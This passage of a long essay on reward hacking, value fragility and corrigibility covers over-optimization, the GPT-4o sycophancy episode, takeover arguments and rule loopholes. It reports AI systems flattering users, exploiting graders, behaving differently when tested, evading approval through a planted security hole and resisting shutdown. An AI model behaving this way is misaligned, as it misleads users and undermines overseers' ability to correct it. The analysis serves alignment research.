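Going from one reward model to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows over-optimization but helps less each time.

Another remedy is to train an ensemble of several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of this approach, one of which concluded that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. An ensemble can catch errors that its members make independently, such as those caused by chance gaps in each one's training, but not errors that all of them learned from the same raters.

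### Raters' systematic errors

Yudkowsky has argued that even a reward model that predicted human ratings perfectly would be dangerous. People's ratings contain regular, predictable mistakes, so the best predictor of their ratings must predict the mistakes too. An AI that maximized the predicted rating would seek out the cases where people give high ratings by mistake. More data wouldn't help, because the reward model already predicts the ratings accurately.

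In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gave the example of an AI asked to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. Dragan also described a study by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere that used tasks with known correct answers. After RLHF, human evaluators rated the model more highly, but it performed worse. It had learned to give answers that were harder for them to evaluate.

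In an online dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a questioner asked Wentworth why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be fatal. Wentworth repeated his view that errors are harmless if they are slight everywhere. He objected to the word "bias" because it suggests that ratings are nearly right, when in many situations they are far from what people want. His example was a theme park visit where queues take up 95% of the time but only about 30% of his memory of the day. A rating he gave afterwards would be very different from how he felt during the visit.

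The questioner replied that he once tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day and ended up reading light books. He thought this was a failure of approximation, since light books are familiar. His example shows that a proxy can be badly wrong about something familiar, so keeping an AI away from strange situations doesn't guarantee that its errors stay small. But the example is consistent with Wentworth's view, because the page count was far off for light books, not slightly off for every book.

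The questioner also wondered whether a trillion examples of happy people might be enough to teach an AI everything that matters about happiness. The AI might still prefer computer emulations of people to biological ones, which he wouldn't mind, but he would be horrified if it preferred beings that act happy but feel nothing. Every happy person in the examples is both biological and conscious, so the AI can't learn from more such examples which of the two properties matters, just as it can't learn from more photographs of dumbbells with arms that the arm is not part of the dumbbell.

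Wentworth replied that an AI would probably learn a roughly human concept of happiness, and that optimizing hard for it might turn out all right if that concept were the AI's target. But he expected training on ratings to make the AI target the rating process instead.

Dragan made a similar point about language models. Ten years ago she worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that people cared about it. Today's models contain that knowledge, but developers train them on a separate reward model instead of using the knowledge as the target. Dragan thinks it is promising to ask the model what people want and use its answers. But she found that a model could reject a plan to fool people into thinking they were happy, then accept the same plan when she asked only for a yes or no.

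### A wrong model of how people choose

A learner that infers what people want from what they do also needs a model of how wants lead to actions. It usually assumes that people choose better options more often. If someone walking to a distant goal stops at a nearer, less valuable place, the learner will infer that the goal isn't worth much, even though the person may just be short-sighted.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be for a learner to infer what people want. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between how people really act and how the learner thinks they act. Their first result applies when actions can vary continuously. For any set of observations and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour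 stays within that limit but whose inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible error, measured by squared distance.

The proof constructs a hypothetical person whose bias affects exactly the actions in the data. Suppose the learner has seen a single action. The person acts as the learner assumes, except that for certain goals this one action becomes far more likely. The bias affects such a narrow range of actions that the person's overall divergence from the learner's model remains tiny, but the learner's only observation falls within that range. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

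Their second result requires behaviour to respond smoothly to what people want. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the value of chocolate must never make them prefer vanilla. The technical condition is called strong log-concavity, with a constant c. If it holds for both the real behaviour and the learner's model, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

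The square of the resulting error is then limited in proportion to the divergence, so reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 lowers the limit on the error by only a factor of 10. The limit can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence caused by a person's false beliefs about the effects of actions. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 (each step into the future counts 1% less than the one before), the bound is 80,000 times the size of the false belief.

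Their experiments were more encouraging than the bound. They simulated short-sighted and overconfident people in small grid worlds, and people with false beliefs about engine power in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They also collected data from 10 real players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. In every case, better models of behaviour led to better inferences, and no small modelling error led to a terrible inference.

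These tests were simple because the learner had to infer only one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues measured the error in the inferred reward, not what people would lose if an AI maximized it. They acknowledge that some environments amplify small differences between rewards, so they couldn't bound that loss without knowing the AI's environment.

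The kind of mistake seems to matter more than its size. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Dragan found that assuming ordinary noisy choice greatly harmed inference when people were biased. But a learner whose model included short-sightedness, and was wrong only about its degree or form, often did much better. The more harmful kind of error includes the assumption that people judge only the rewards within each clip, which made Marklund and colleagues' learner mistake means for ends. A plan to learn human values from behaviour may therefore work with a rough model of human psychology, as long as the model includes the right biases.

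### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. An earlier OpenAI account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

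OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The release began on April 24 and was complete the next day. By Sunday, April 27, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

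The trial was a poor check on the new signal because both relied on what users liked, so a model trained to please users would be expected to do well in it. The testers who noticed something wrong instead judged the model by their own sense of how it should behave. OpenAI later called its decision to release the model a mistake and said it would block future releases over such concerns, even when the measurements look good.

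OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes. The most likely explanation is that users' ratings were systematically wrong about flattery and the new mix of signals gave those ratings too much weight. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the way developers combine several signals pushes training towards the wrong behaviour.

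Modest optimization was enough to exploit the mismatch. The harm was limited because people could see the result within days and still had the old model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a brief failure could reach many who were asking for personal advice.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF while leading alignment work at OpenAI, gave a much graver warning in Toronto in November 2026, saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. He put the risk of a takeover in the following year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He is also concerned that models can detect when they are being tested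 and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Good evidence supports the first step of this argument. The legal model, the models trained on rubrics and GPT-4o all learned behaviour that raised their scores and made their answers worse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. A model can raise its score by exploiting any of the judge's biases, which include preferences for long answers, flattery and statements that the answer is correct.

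The claim that a model could go from giving bad answers to taking over rests more on argument than on experiment. In Dragan's example, a coding model gets good feedback whenever engineers put its code into use, so it learns to produce code that gets used, including code with flaws they can't easily spot. Later, the engineers give it more freedom to run experiments. The best way to get more code into use may then be to plant a security hole that lets the model skip their approval. The model would be working against the people who oversee it while still pursuing the same goal.

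This requires a model that can pursue its goal competently in situations unlike its training. Dragan thinks the risk is much smaller without that ability. She also thinks a model that believed people wanted as much code as possible would be less dangerous than one that knew they didn't but pursued that goal anyway, because the mistaken model would have no reason to hide what it was doing and people could correct it. So an AI that misunderstands what people want may be safer than one that understands but pursues something else.

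Some of the evidence counts against the warning. Larger reward models and more data both made over-optimization less severe, and in Gao and colleagues' test the larger language model didn't exploit its proxy more than the smaller one did. The measured losses were in quality, and developers could stop them by returning to an earlier version. Christiano accepts part of this. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for individual exploits to help for the next few generations of models, but he doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

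Gao and colleagues' reassuring result is weak evidence about such a system. They said that their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas might break down for models that were. The evidence that models exploit graders is strong, but none of these experiments can support an estimate like a 10% probability of takeover.

### Failures that safe experiments can't contain

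In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what an experiment or mathematical model would need in order to test the most extreme claim about Goodhart's law, that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They took no position on whether the claim is true.

They start from a common argument for the claim. People can't specify their values perfectly, and an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources. People need those surroundings to survive, and a powerful enough AI would get around any restrictions on what it does. To test this argument, a model has to include each of its steps, just as a model of whether a rocket will miss the moon has to let the moon move. Kovarik and colleagues derive four conditions:

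- Things people care about, such as happiness or harm, can't be built-in labels. An environment with one action called "help" and another called "harm" is no use.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in the environment.
- Some outcomes must stand for human extinction.
- The AI must have some way around its restrictions. It might persuade other agents to act for it, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions, or use features of the environment that its designers didn't know about.

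The environment must also be a serious attempt to represent the real world. The reward-model experiments don't come close to meeting these conditions. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the language model writes an answer and gets a score, with nothing to dismantle, nobody to harm and no restrictions to escape. The gentle fall in answer quality is therefore no evidence that a far more powerful optimizer would do only gentle damage, and it doesn't show that such an optimizer would cause a catastrophe either.

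Each condition makes an environment more complicated, and an environment that met them all might be too complicated for anyone to prove what an optimal AI would do in it. Testing the claim on real systems might require building the kind of AI that could cause the disaster. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk, if it exists.

They note that the claim concerns unlimited optimization, which may never be achievable. They also suggest that researchers might be able to split the argument into parts and study each in a simpler setting. For example, researchers could test whether a model with no way to do serious harm evades restrictions.

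## People acting on other people's values

People also act on imperfect ideas of what others value. A daughter who chooses a care home for her father may know him well, but her idea of a good life for him differs somewhat from his. Such differences usually do little harm. If strong optimization made every small difference in values disastrous, this should apply to differences between two people as well as to those between a person and an AI.

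### The argument applied to people

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the lesson many readers take from Yudkowsky that extreme optimization of slightly wrong values leads to a worthless future. Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has found. If two value functions stop being correlated in the larger space that a powerful optimizer searches, the outcome that scores highest on one will, on average, score no higher on the other than a random outcome would. Yudkowsky, like most people, sees little value in a random arrangement of matter.

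This argument also applies to people. Yudkowsky considers futures without boredom or contact with reality ruined, but Carlsmith has friends who would accept them. If they still would after careful reflection, their ideal future would be as worthless to Yudkowsky as one full of paperclips, the standard example of a pointless AI goal.

People with very similar philosophies can also want opposite extremes. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Both would welcome a cure for a painful disease. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians would empty it of anything that could suffer. Classical utilitarians might even split over slightly different ideas of the perfect pleasure.

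The same reasoning applies to one person at different times. Someone who reads a book or falls in love may end up with slightly different values, and not because they reasoned better. If any difference in values were fatal, people could trust only their present selves with the future. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He argues that anyone who rejects this conclusion has to give up one of the premises or explain why people are different from AIs.

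### Possible answers

One answer is that people would converge on the same values if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky expects AIs' values to go wrong because reality corrects false beliefs but not values. This is equally true of people. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make their values converge.

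*Better Futures*, a 2025 collection of essays from the research organization Forethought, gives more reasons for doubt. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence about where more reflection would lead them. Similarly, two people who set out from the same spot are close together after walking 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. People also agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

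In notes on value fragility from 2024, Carlsmith guessed that slightly different versions of the same person would often reach the same values. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if the futures other people would choose after reflection were pretty great by his own standards. He may be right, but convergence seems too uncertain to explain why people should trust one another more than an AI.

A more modest answer is that people's values differ in ways that do little harm. People often disagree about how much weight to give freedom or security, and moderate errors in weighting can make very little difference. But some people leave out things that others consider essential, such as contact with reality. Selfish people leave out one another. If Bob and Sally are both selfish, each wants good things for themselves and not for the other. Selfish desires might become easy to satisfy in a very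 rich world, leaving most resources for other purposes. Carlsmith points out that if this solves the problem for people, developers might be able to give AIs values that are easy to satisfy too.

The remaining option is to accept that almost anyone else would create a worthless future if given total power. This view is consistent, but Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better. He also notes that this has rarely been tested, because people live together under laws and other limits on power, and nobody has ever been able to rearrange the galaxies. Peaceful coexistence is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if one person's values were optimized without limit.

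So he thinks the problem is partly about the balance of power. But dividing power among many AIs wouldn't be enough if their respective goals were to make paperclips, staples and thumb tacks. Someone who cares about good outcomes would still need enough power to protect those outcomes.

A reader of the essay questioned whether adding powerful beings with different values always makes things worse for everyone else. If it did, human population growth would be bad for each of us, because it reduces our share of power. The reader doubted that a person would be better off among 800 million people than among 8 billion. This is a good objection to the idea that any difference in values is dangerous. It applies much less to a single agent that nobody can restrain. The reader also accepted that AIs could be dangerous if they were warlike or united against humans.

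### Turner's brother

In 2022, Turner applied the argument to himself and his brother in an imaginary dialogue with Yudkowsky. Turner wants his brother to have a good life by the brother's own standards, but his idea of what that means is presumably imperfect. If optimization magnifies every error, and Turner lived for a very long time and became far more intelligent, he should eventually create a future that his brother deeply regrets, but Turner is confident that he wouldn't.

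He concludes that either his concern for his brother is already free of the relevant errors, he is wrong about what he would do, or the argument is wrong. He thinks it's the last of these, or at least that the argument doesn't apply to real agents in the way its supporters believe.

The imaginary Yudkowsky replies that evolution selected for care between relatives and built complex machinery to support it, and that an AI would lack this machinery. Turner answers that this explains where the machinery came from, not how it works. If evolution could produce concern for others that survives in a world very unlike the ancestral one, such concern can't require a perfect concept of what is good for them. This doesn't show that developers know how to build such concern into an AI.

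Another reply is that people's errors don't matter because people don't search hard enough. Turner complains that nobody has made clear what "hard enough" means, but he gives an example of how search can magnify errors. A person can choose either a book worth 10 or one of a number of widgets worth 1 each. The person's estimates of these values contain random errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget. Someone who picks the prize with the highest estimate gets a widget about 13% of the time when there are 10 widgets, 68% when there are 100, and more than 99% when there are 1,000.

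Turner accepts that, out of a vast number of plans for improving himself, the highest-rated one might be bad for his brother. He knows this, so he wouldn't choose a plan that way.

The example is a serious problem for the claim that every imperfection is fatal, but it depends on Turner's prediction about himself. Nobody has yet become vastly more intelligent, and he has acknowledged that people may find it hard to do so without changing their values. He also later came to think his presentation was somewhat confused.

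### What protects the brother

Turner can ask his brother what he wants. Suppose Turner wrongly believes his brother would love to live by the sea. If he maximized his brother's good according to that belief, he would move him to the coast. If he asks first, he learns in one conversation that his brother hates the damp, and can correct the mistake before acting on it. Asking helps because Turner treats his idea of his brother's good as an estimate that his brother can correct.

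An AI could likewise treat its concept of human values as an estimate that people can correct. Turner quotes an objection from *Goodhart's Curse* that developers might define this treatment incorrectly, and optimization would then magnify their error. For example, an AI might count any answer as a correction, including one it had pressured someone into giving.

Caring about consent would protect the brother even if Turner were sure he knew best. An AI that only needed people to say yes could persuade or deceive them, much as a language model can learn to win approval with bad answers. To protect people, it would have to care whether they understood the plan and were free to refuse, and it could get this concept of consent slightly wrong too.

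The brother is also safer because Turner doesn't search a trillion plans for the one that scores highest on a fixed formula. A commenter on the dialogue suggested a further protection related to empowerment, which roughly means keeping many options open. Because predictions about a given date tend to become more accurate as the date approaches, Turner could leave his brother able to make major choices later instead of deciding the next 50 years now.

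An AI could have all these protections, since none of them depends on being human or related to the person it is helping. But understanding people well wouldn't be enough. Training would also have to make the AI care about their choices, a step Wentworth considered less likely to succeed than learning what people value. The example suggests that an AI could treat someone well with only a fairly rough idea of what is good for them, if it reliably asked first and accepted a refusal.

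### How extreme the optimization has to be

In his 2024 notes, Carlsmith defined value fragility as the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly even after reflection, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, be worth little to the other. This is separate from the claim that slightly different people would reach different values after reflection. If both claims were true, most people would have reason to dread one another's ideal futures.

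The definition requires intense optimization because similar values often lead to the same actions in ordinary circumstances. An AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty might behave almost exactly like one with the right ideas until it had far more options. Making paperclips is a misleading example because the goal has so little in common with human values that even a mild effort at it produces almost nothing people care about. Carlsmith considers it an open question how much optimization it takes before more similar values lead to different outcomes.

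He also doubts that every superintelligent system would optimize so intensely. The usual picture assumes that the AI cares only about outcomes, cares about the distant future as much as the present, and values twice the resources twice as much. An AI might instead get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and need whole galaxies only for the last 1%. If trying to take over the world were risky, that AI would have much less reason to try.

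Some values aren't fragile. Someone who only wants at least one paperclip to exist would be completely satisfied if an AI filled the universe with them. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might find the same universe acceptable, although most people would consider it worthless.

### Giving some weight to other people's values

Carlsmith thinks an AI that cared even a little about satisfying other people's values could avoid much of the problem, especially if those values need few resources. For example, suppose an AI controls 1 million units of resources, and each unit it spends on its own goal is worth 1 to it. It also cares about people, and counts giving them everything they want as worth 10,000, or 1% of its own best outcome. If people with r units get a share r/(1 + r) of what they want, the AI maximizes

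(1,000,000 − r) + 10,000 × r/(1 + r).

It gives people 99 units. They get 99% of what they want from about 0.01% of the resources.

If people's satisfaction rises in proportion to their resources, they need all 1 million units to get everything they want. A unit spent on them is worth only 0.01 to the AI, so the AI gives them nothing. A little concern can therefore protect people whose needs are limited but do nothing for those who always want more. The AI also has to know how to help people without letting its own goals distort its idea of what they want.

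Sharing resources with an AI could change how it behaves before it has control. An AI with different values might expect a future run by humans to be worthless to it, and so risk a takeover even with a low chance of success. A believable promise of a share would leave it less to gain from a takeover. The promise helps less if a takeover is easy and nearly certain to work, since the AI might then act just to get the last 1% of the resources.

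People could also trade. Forethought imagines one group that would be happy with a pleasant human society in the Milky Way and another that wants the greatest total wellbeing. If the second group takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. People whose values are more alike may have less to gain from trade. Two people who worship different gods may want the same resources for incompatible forms of worship, while either could more easily make a deal with an environmentalist.

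### Values without a settled meaning

Wentworth had used the 2ε bound to argue that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation, and he thought Carlsmith's notes had missed this. He said the point mattered most for the discussion of caring about others. In extreme circumstances, one person's idea of what would satisfy another's values may differ greatly from the other person's own idea. In the hardest cases, even a person's own understanding of their values may have no clear meaning.

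Suppose an AI is trying to give Alice what she wants, and can make a thousand copies of her, alter their personalities and merge them back into one person. Alice has never considered this. She might welcome it after one conversation and be horrified after another. The AI may score the plan highly using its concept of her values, but there may be no correct score to compare that with.

This problem is deeper than a mistake about the sea. Turner's brother knows he hates the damp, so asking him settles the matter. But if Alice has no settled view about merging copies, her answer may depend on how the AI describes the plan. The 2ε bound doesn't apply either, because it assumes every reachable outcome has a definite true value. An AI that cared about Alice would have good reason to avoid irreversible plans like this, or at least to let her get used to new possibilities gradually.

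### Far short of the best, or worthless

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that even a future of great abundance could lose most of its potential value through moral errors. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a coin flip between those two, and they call a future "mostly great" if its value is higher than that.

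A "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people on a restored Earth and beyond could still contain a serious error that its inhabitants didn't notice. They might treat conscious digital minds badly, for example, or live in bliss without the knowledge and friendship that make a life good. If more total wellbeing is better, a society that stayed in one solar system could also miss nearly all the value possible.

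Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. In one example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

One factor in that example is almost completely missing. If all six were 10% below their maximum instead, the product would be 0.53, which is still mostly great. But twenty factors, each 5% below the maximum, give a product of 0.36. So if the model is right, a single small error does little harm, but one large error or many small ones can lose most of the value.

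The model also implies that very good futures would be rare if nobody aimed for them. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. Only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48, and fewer than 2% are worth at least half that much. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't conclude that a good future is this unlikely, because people may aim for one. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of its potential value.

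Losing most of the achievable value is very different from losing all of it. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to the resources people use well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. It would contain an enormous number of wonderful lives, while a universe of paperclips would contain none. Neth's distinction between ideal and actual loss applies here too, because the Milky Way society falls far short of the best possible future but is a vast improvement on the present.

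The product model supports Yudkowsky's claim that a future shaped by the wrong values would be almost worthless much less well than it supports the claim that such a future would fall far short of the best. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, a guaranteed future worth 0.1 is better than a gamble with a 5% chance of the best future and extinction otherwise, but worse than the same gamble with a 20% chance. They add that someone could accept this ranking and still think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives in this way.

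## An AI that follows instructions instead of maximizing values

AI companies mostly train their systems to do what users ask and to refuse harmful requests, not to run the future according to human values. Such a system may need a much less exact grasp of human values than one that maximizes them. Carlsmith made this case in November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic, in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

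### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructs their central argument in four steps:

- Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange motives that happened to earn high reward in training.
- The world that best satisfies those motives is nearly worthless by human standards.
- A superintelligent AI could take over the world and then get what it most wants.
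- So if people build superintelligent AI with current methods, they will end up with a nearly worthless world.

This matches what Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book's online supplement. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they accept that AIs are helpful to most users most of the time, but say that AIs pursue strange aims that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, they add that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such an AI used the world's resources for its own ends, people would tend to die as a side effect.

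*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* argues that even rare misbehaviour is worrying, because nearly every choice becomes extreme for a superintelligence, which has options that nobody has had before. Nearly all the food in a modern shop would likewise have been extreme for our distant ancestors. It also argues that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, and cites a theorem that when a linear function is maximized over a region with flat sides, at least one corner is always among the best points.

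The theorem gives less support than it seems to because, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an omitted quantity is reduced only if it competes with the rewarded one. Carlsmith calls this passage notably insufficient to justify the claim that value is fragile.

Carlsmith treats the argument as a new version of the one in "Value is Fragile", in which the AI has strange motives instead of lacking a taste for novelty. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky distinguishes the two. He says the book doesn't rely heavily on the older argument because he no longer expects an AI's values to come so close to human ones. He expects an AI to get some parts of human value roughly right on its training data, but to rate most highly an outcome completely different from what humans value. On this view, the error is enormous for the outcomes that matter, so the 2ε bound is too loose to be reassuring.

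### What Carlsmith grants

Carlsmith isn't sure that AIs will have strange motives. A language model learns concepts such as honesty from a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains it to be helpful, so later training can build its motives out of those concepts. Evolution couldn't build human motives out of the concept of genetic fitness, because humans didn't have that concept until recently. Carlsmith also complains that people treat each alarming incident with a chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the lack of more incidents as evidence that it is easier.

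A reader objected that good behaviour from today's systems is weak evidence, because an AI that wanted only reward would behave well for as long as its developers could catch it misbehaving, and might stop once they couldn't. The objection is fair, but it applies more to an AI that understands its situation and plans ahead than to one that simply learned an odd concept.

For the sake of argument, Carlsmith accepts the strange motives. He also accepts that an AI optimizing extremely hard for long-term goals that aren't exactly right would create a world of almost no value to people. He concludes only that current methods can't produce what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that people could safely let shape the whole future with nobody able to stop it.

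Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for a corrigible AI instead. He uses the word loosely for an AI with imperfect motives that still follows instructions and doesn't resist correction or shutdown. He points out that even a sovereign AI with perfect values would probably take over the world, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. As he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better aim for now, but expect attempts to build it to fail.

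### Judging actions and maximizing outcomes

Suppose an agent will tell five lies next week if it refuses to lie today. An agent that wants to tell as few lies as possible will lie today, but one that checks each action and rejects any that is a lie will refuse, regardless of what happens next week.

Carlsmith wants AIs to follow instructions in each action they take, rather than try to maximize how many they follow over time. Suppose an AI that carries out 100 instructions a day is ordered to shut down. If it wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over the next year, it would ignore the order and carry out 36,500 others. If it considered only whether its present action follows its instructions, it would shut down.

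People will also want AIs that can pursue distant outcomes, for example by running a business for ten years. Carlsmith thinks an AI can do this because its instructions call for it, without caring about the outcome for its own sake. He compares such an AI to someone who works tirelessly to save children's lives because they are trying to be virtuous. Different copies of the AI would have different instructions, and none would have a plan for all the galaxies.

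Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful agents will come to maximize one consistent function, since an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money by trading in a circle. Carlsmith replies that an agent that refuses to lie can rank its options consistently at every moment, even if no fixed ranking of outcomes explains all its choices over time. The losses from inconsistency may also be too small to matter. Someone who wants to succeed usually gains more from exercise or a course in public speaking than from making their preferences perfectly consistent.

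He takes a simpler version of the worry more seriously. An AI that is not allowed to break the law will find it harder to make money, so the task creates pressure against the rule.

### Recognizing cats

Carlsmith compares following instructions to sorting photographs. One system looks through a set of pictures, identifies the ones that contain cats and chooses one of them. Another does the same with possible actions, identifying those that fit a common-sense reading of its instructions and choosing one. In a December 2025 talk, he noted that an image classifier can label a slightly altered picture of a gorilla "school bus". The classifier's concepts therefore differ from ours, but it can still be reliable on the photographs people actually give it, including many unlike those it trained on.

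Producing the most cat-like image possible tests an AI's concept of a cat more severely than classifying pictures does. A classifier has to be right only about the pictures it receives, while a maximizer goes wherever the score is highest, as in the dispute over faces. Carlsmith thinks rules against bad behaviour work like filters. An honest person makes sure that what they do is honest enough, then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

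To show how much error a filter can tolerate, he imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, may also disagree about what counts as honest in bizarre hypothetical cases. If you trust Sally in an unusual situation, the difference between their concepts makes you a little less sure of Bob, but it doesn't give you reason to expect him to lie.

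On Carlsmith's account, an AI with strange motives is safe if, in every situation where it could successfully act against people, it either follows its instructions or fails in a way that isn't catastrophic, such as producing nonsense. He adds that even the most "schmonest" possible action (one that maximizes an AI's slightly different version of honesty) would probably be odd rather than dangerous, because it doesn't require power, whereas nearly any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. He says he has seen underdeveloped arguments that value is fragile, but no comparable argument that corrigibility is. Such an argument would have to show that slightly different decision rules, with identical behaviour in training, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power.

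This is a strong point against inferring disaster from the mere existence of an error. But the comparison with photographs leaves out that an AI with a difficult task may benefit a great deal from a forbidden action mistaken for an allowed one, whereas someone choosing a cat picture gains nothing from a gorilla mistaken for a cat.

### Loopholes

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose 1% of the plans an AI thinks of break some rule, and its concept of the rule misses one in 1,000 of those. One plan in 100,000 then breaks the rule and gets past the filter. If breaking the rule doesn't help with the task, the AI ends up choosing such a plan about 0.001% of the time, however many plans it considers. But if every plan that breaks the rule is better for the task than every plan that doesn't, the chance depends on the search:

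| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a plan that breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

The filter catches 99.9% of forbidden plans in every row. A concept that the AI never maximizes can therefore still come under strong optimization pressure if the AI is maximizing something else and the concept is used to rule out plans.

Researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour, and Carlsmith considers it perhaps the most central difficulty for corrigibility. Even an AI with a perfect human concept of lying might find a way to take over the world without telling a lie. A more human-like concept would remove the errors in the table but wouldn't rule out this kind of plan.

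He mainly answers that safety doesn't have to depend on the AI's motives alone, because developers can also limit what the AI is able to do, leaving it few routes to power, all of them risky. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, so even a slight desire for more resources would be enough to motivate one. An AI of intermediate ability might have that desire but not act on it, because it dislikes the methods, fears failure or is satisfied with what it has. Developers could also use AIs with short-term goals for work such as monitoring other AIs, and could have AIs look for gaps in the instructions before anyone relies on them.

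A rule also needs the right weight. Suppose an AI is as averse to breaking the law as it would be to losing $60,000. It will turn down an illegal plan that earns $150,000 if a legal one earns $100,000, but it will break the law if it becomes clever enough to find an illegal plan that earns $10 million. An infinite aversion would prevent that, but the AI might then refuse to send an email because of a one-in-a-billion chance that sending it is illegal. Carlsmith favours a finite weight, which would have to be large enough to outweigh the gain from the best forbidden option the AI can find, and that gain grows as the AI becomes more capable.

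He sees a reason to expect milder failures if the AI pursues its task only because it wants to follow instructions. A flaw in its concept of following instructions may then weaken its effort on the task as well as its restraint. The AI would become less useful in strange situations, but people can cope with that. This is less reassuring if training also gives the AI other aims. *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target* lists roughly four objectives in current training: predicting the data, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. A model trained on such a mixture might not follow its instructions at a critical moment.

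### The shutdown button

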